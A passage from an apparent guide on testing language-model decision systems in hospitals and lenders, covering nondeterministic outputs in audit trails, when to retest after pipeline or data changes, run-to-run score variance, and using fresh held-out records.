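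*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) argues that any flip rate above zero makes an audit trail unreliable, because running the same input again may give a different decision. This is a good reason to store the original answer rather than rely on a rerun. Repeated runs are still useful for showing whether the disputed answer was typical. If the model gives that answer in only 2 of 50 runs, the patient's result was probably unusual, and the hospital might take a majority vote of several runs in future.

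### When to retest

All five steps need repeating after a change to the serializer, the fields it keeps or the length limit. Duke University's switch from searching whole records to searching a two-year window is one such change, because it alters what can reach the model. If only the language model changes, every step except the round trip needs repeating.

Changes in a hospital's data are also a reason to retest. A laboratory might start reporting creatinine in different units, or a new site may use different codes or date formats. Doctors might begin ordering lactate for every patient, which would change what a missing result means. Lenders should likewise retest when they add a product or change how they record missed payments.

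The hospital can run a small set of records every week to catch unannounced changes. It should compare the results with the normal variation between identical runs, which can shift even average scores. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of how well models support medical claims with exact quotes, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7% on one measure in three rounds with the same questions and settings. A hospital that ran the test once before an update and once after could have mistaken the rise from 60.3% to 68.8% for an improvement.

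Testing on the same records each time allows paired comparisons between the old and new versions. But staff may gradually adjust the prompt to suit those records, so each full retest should also include recent records that nobody used while making changes.
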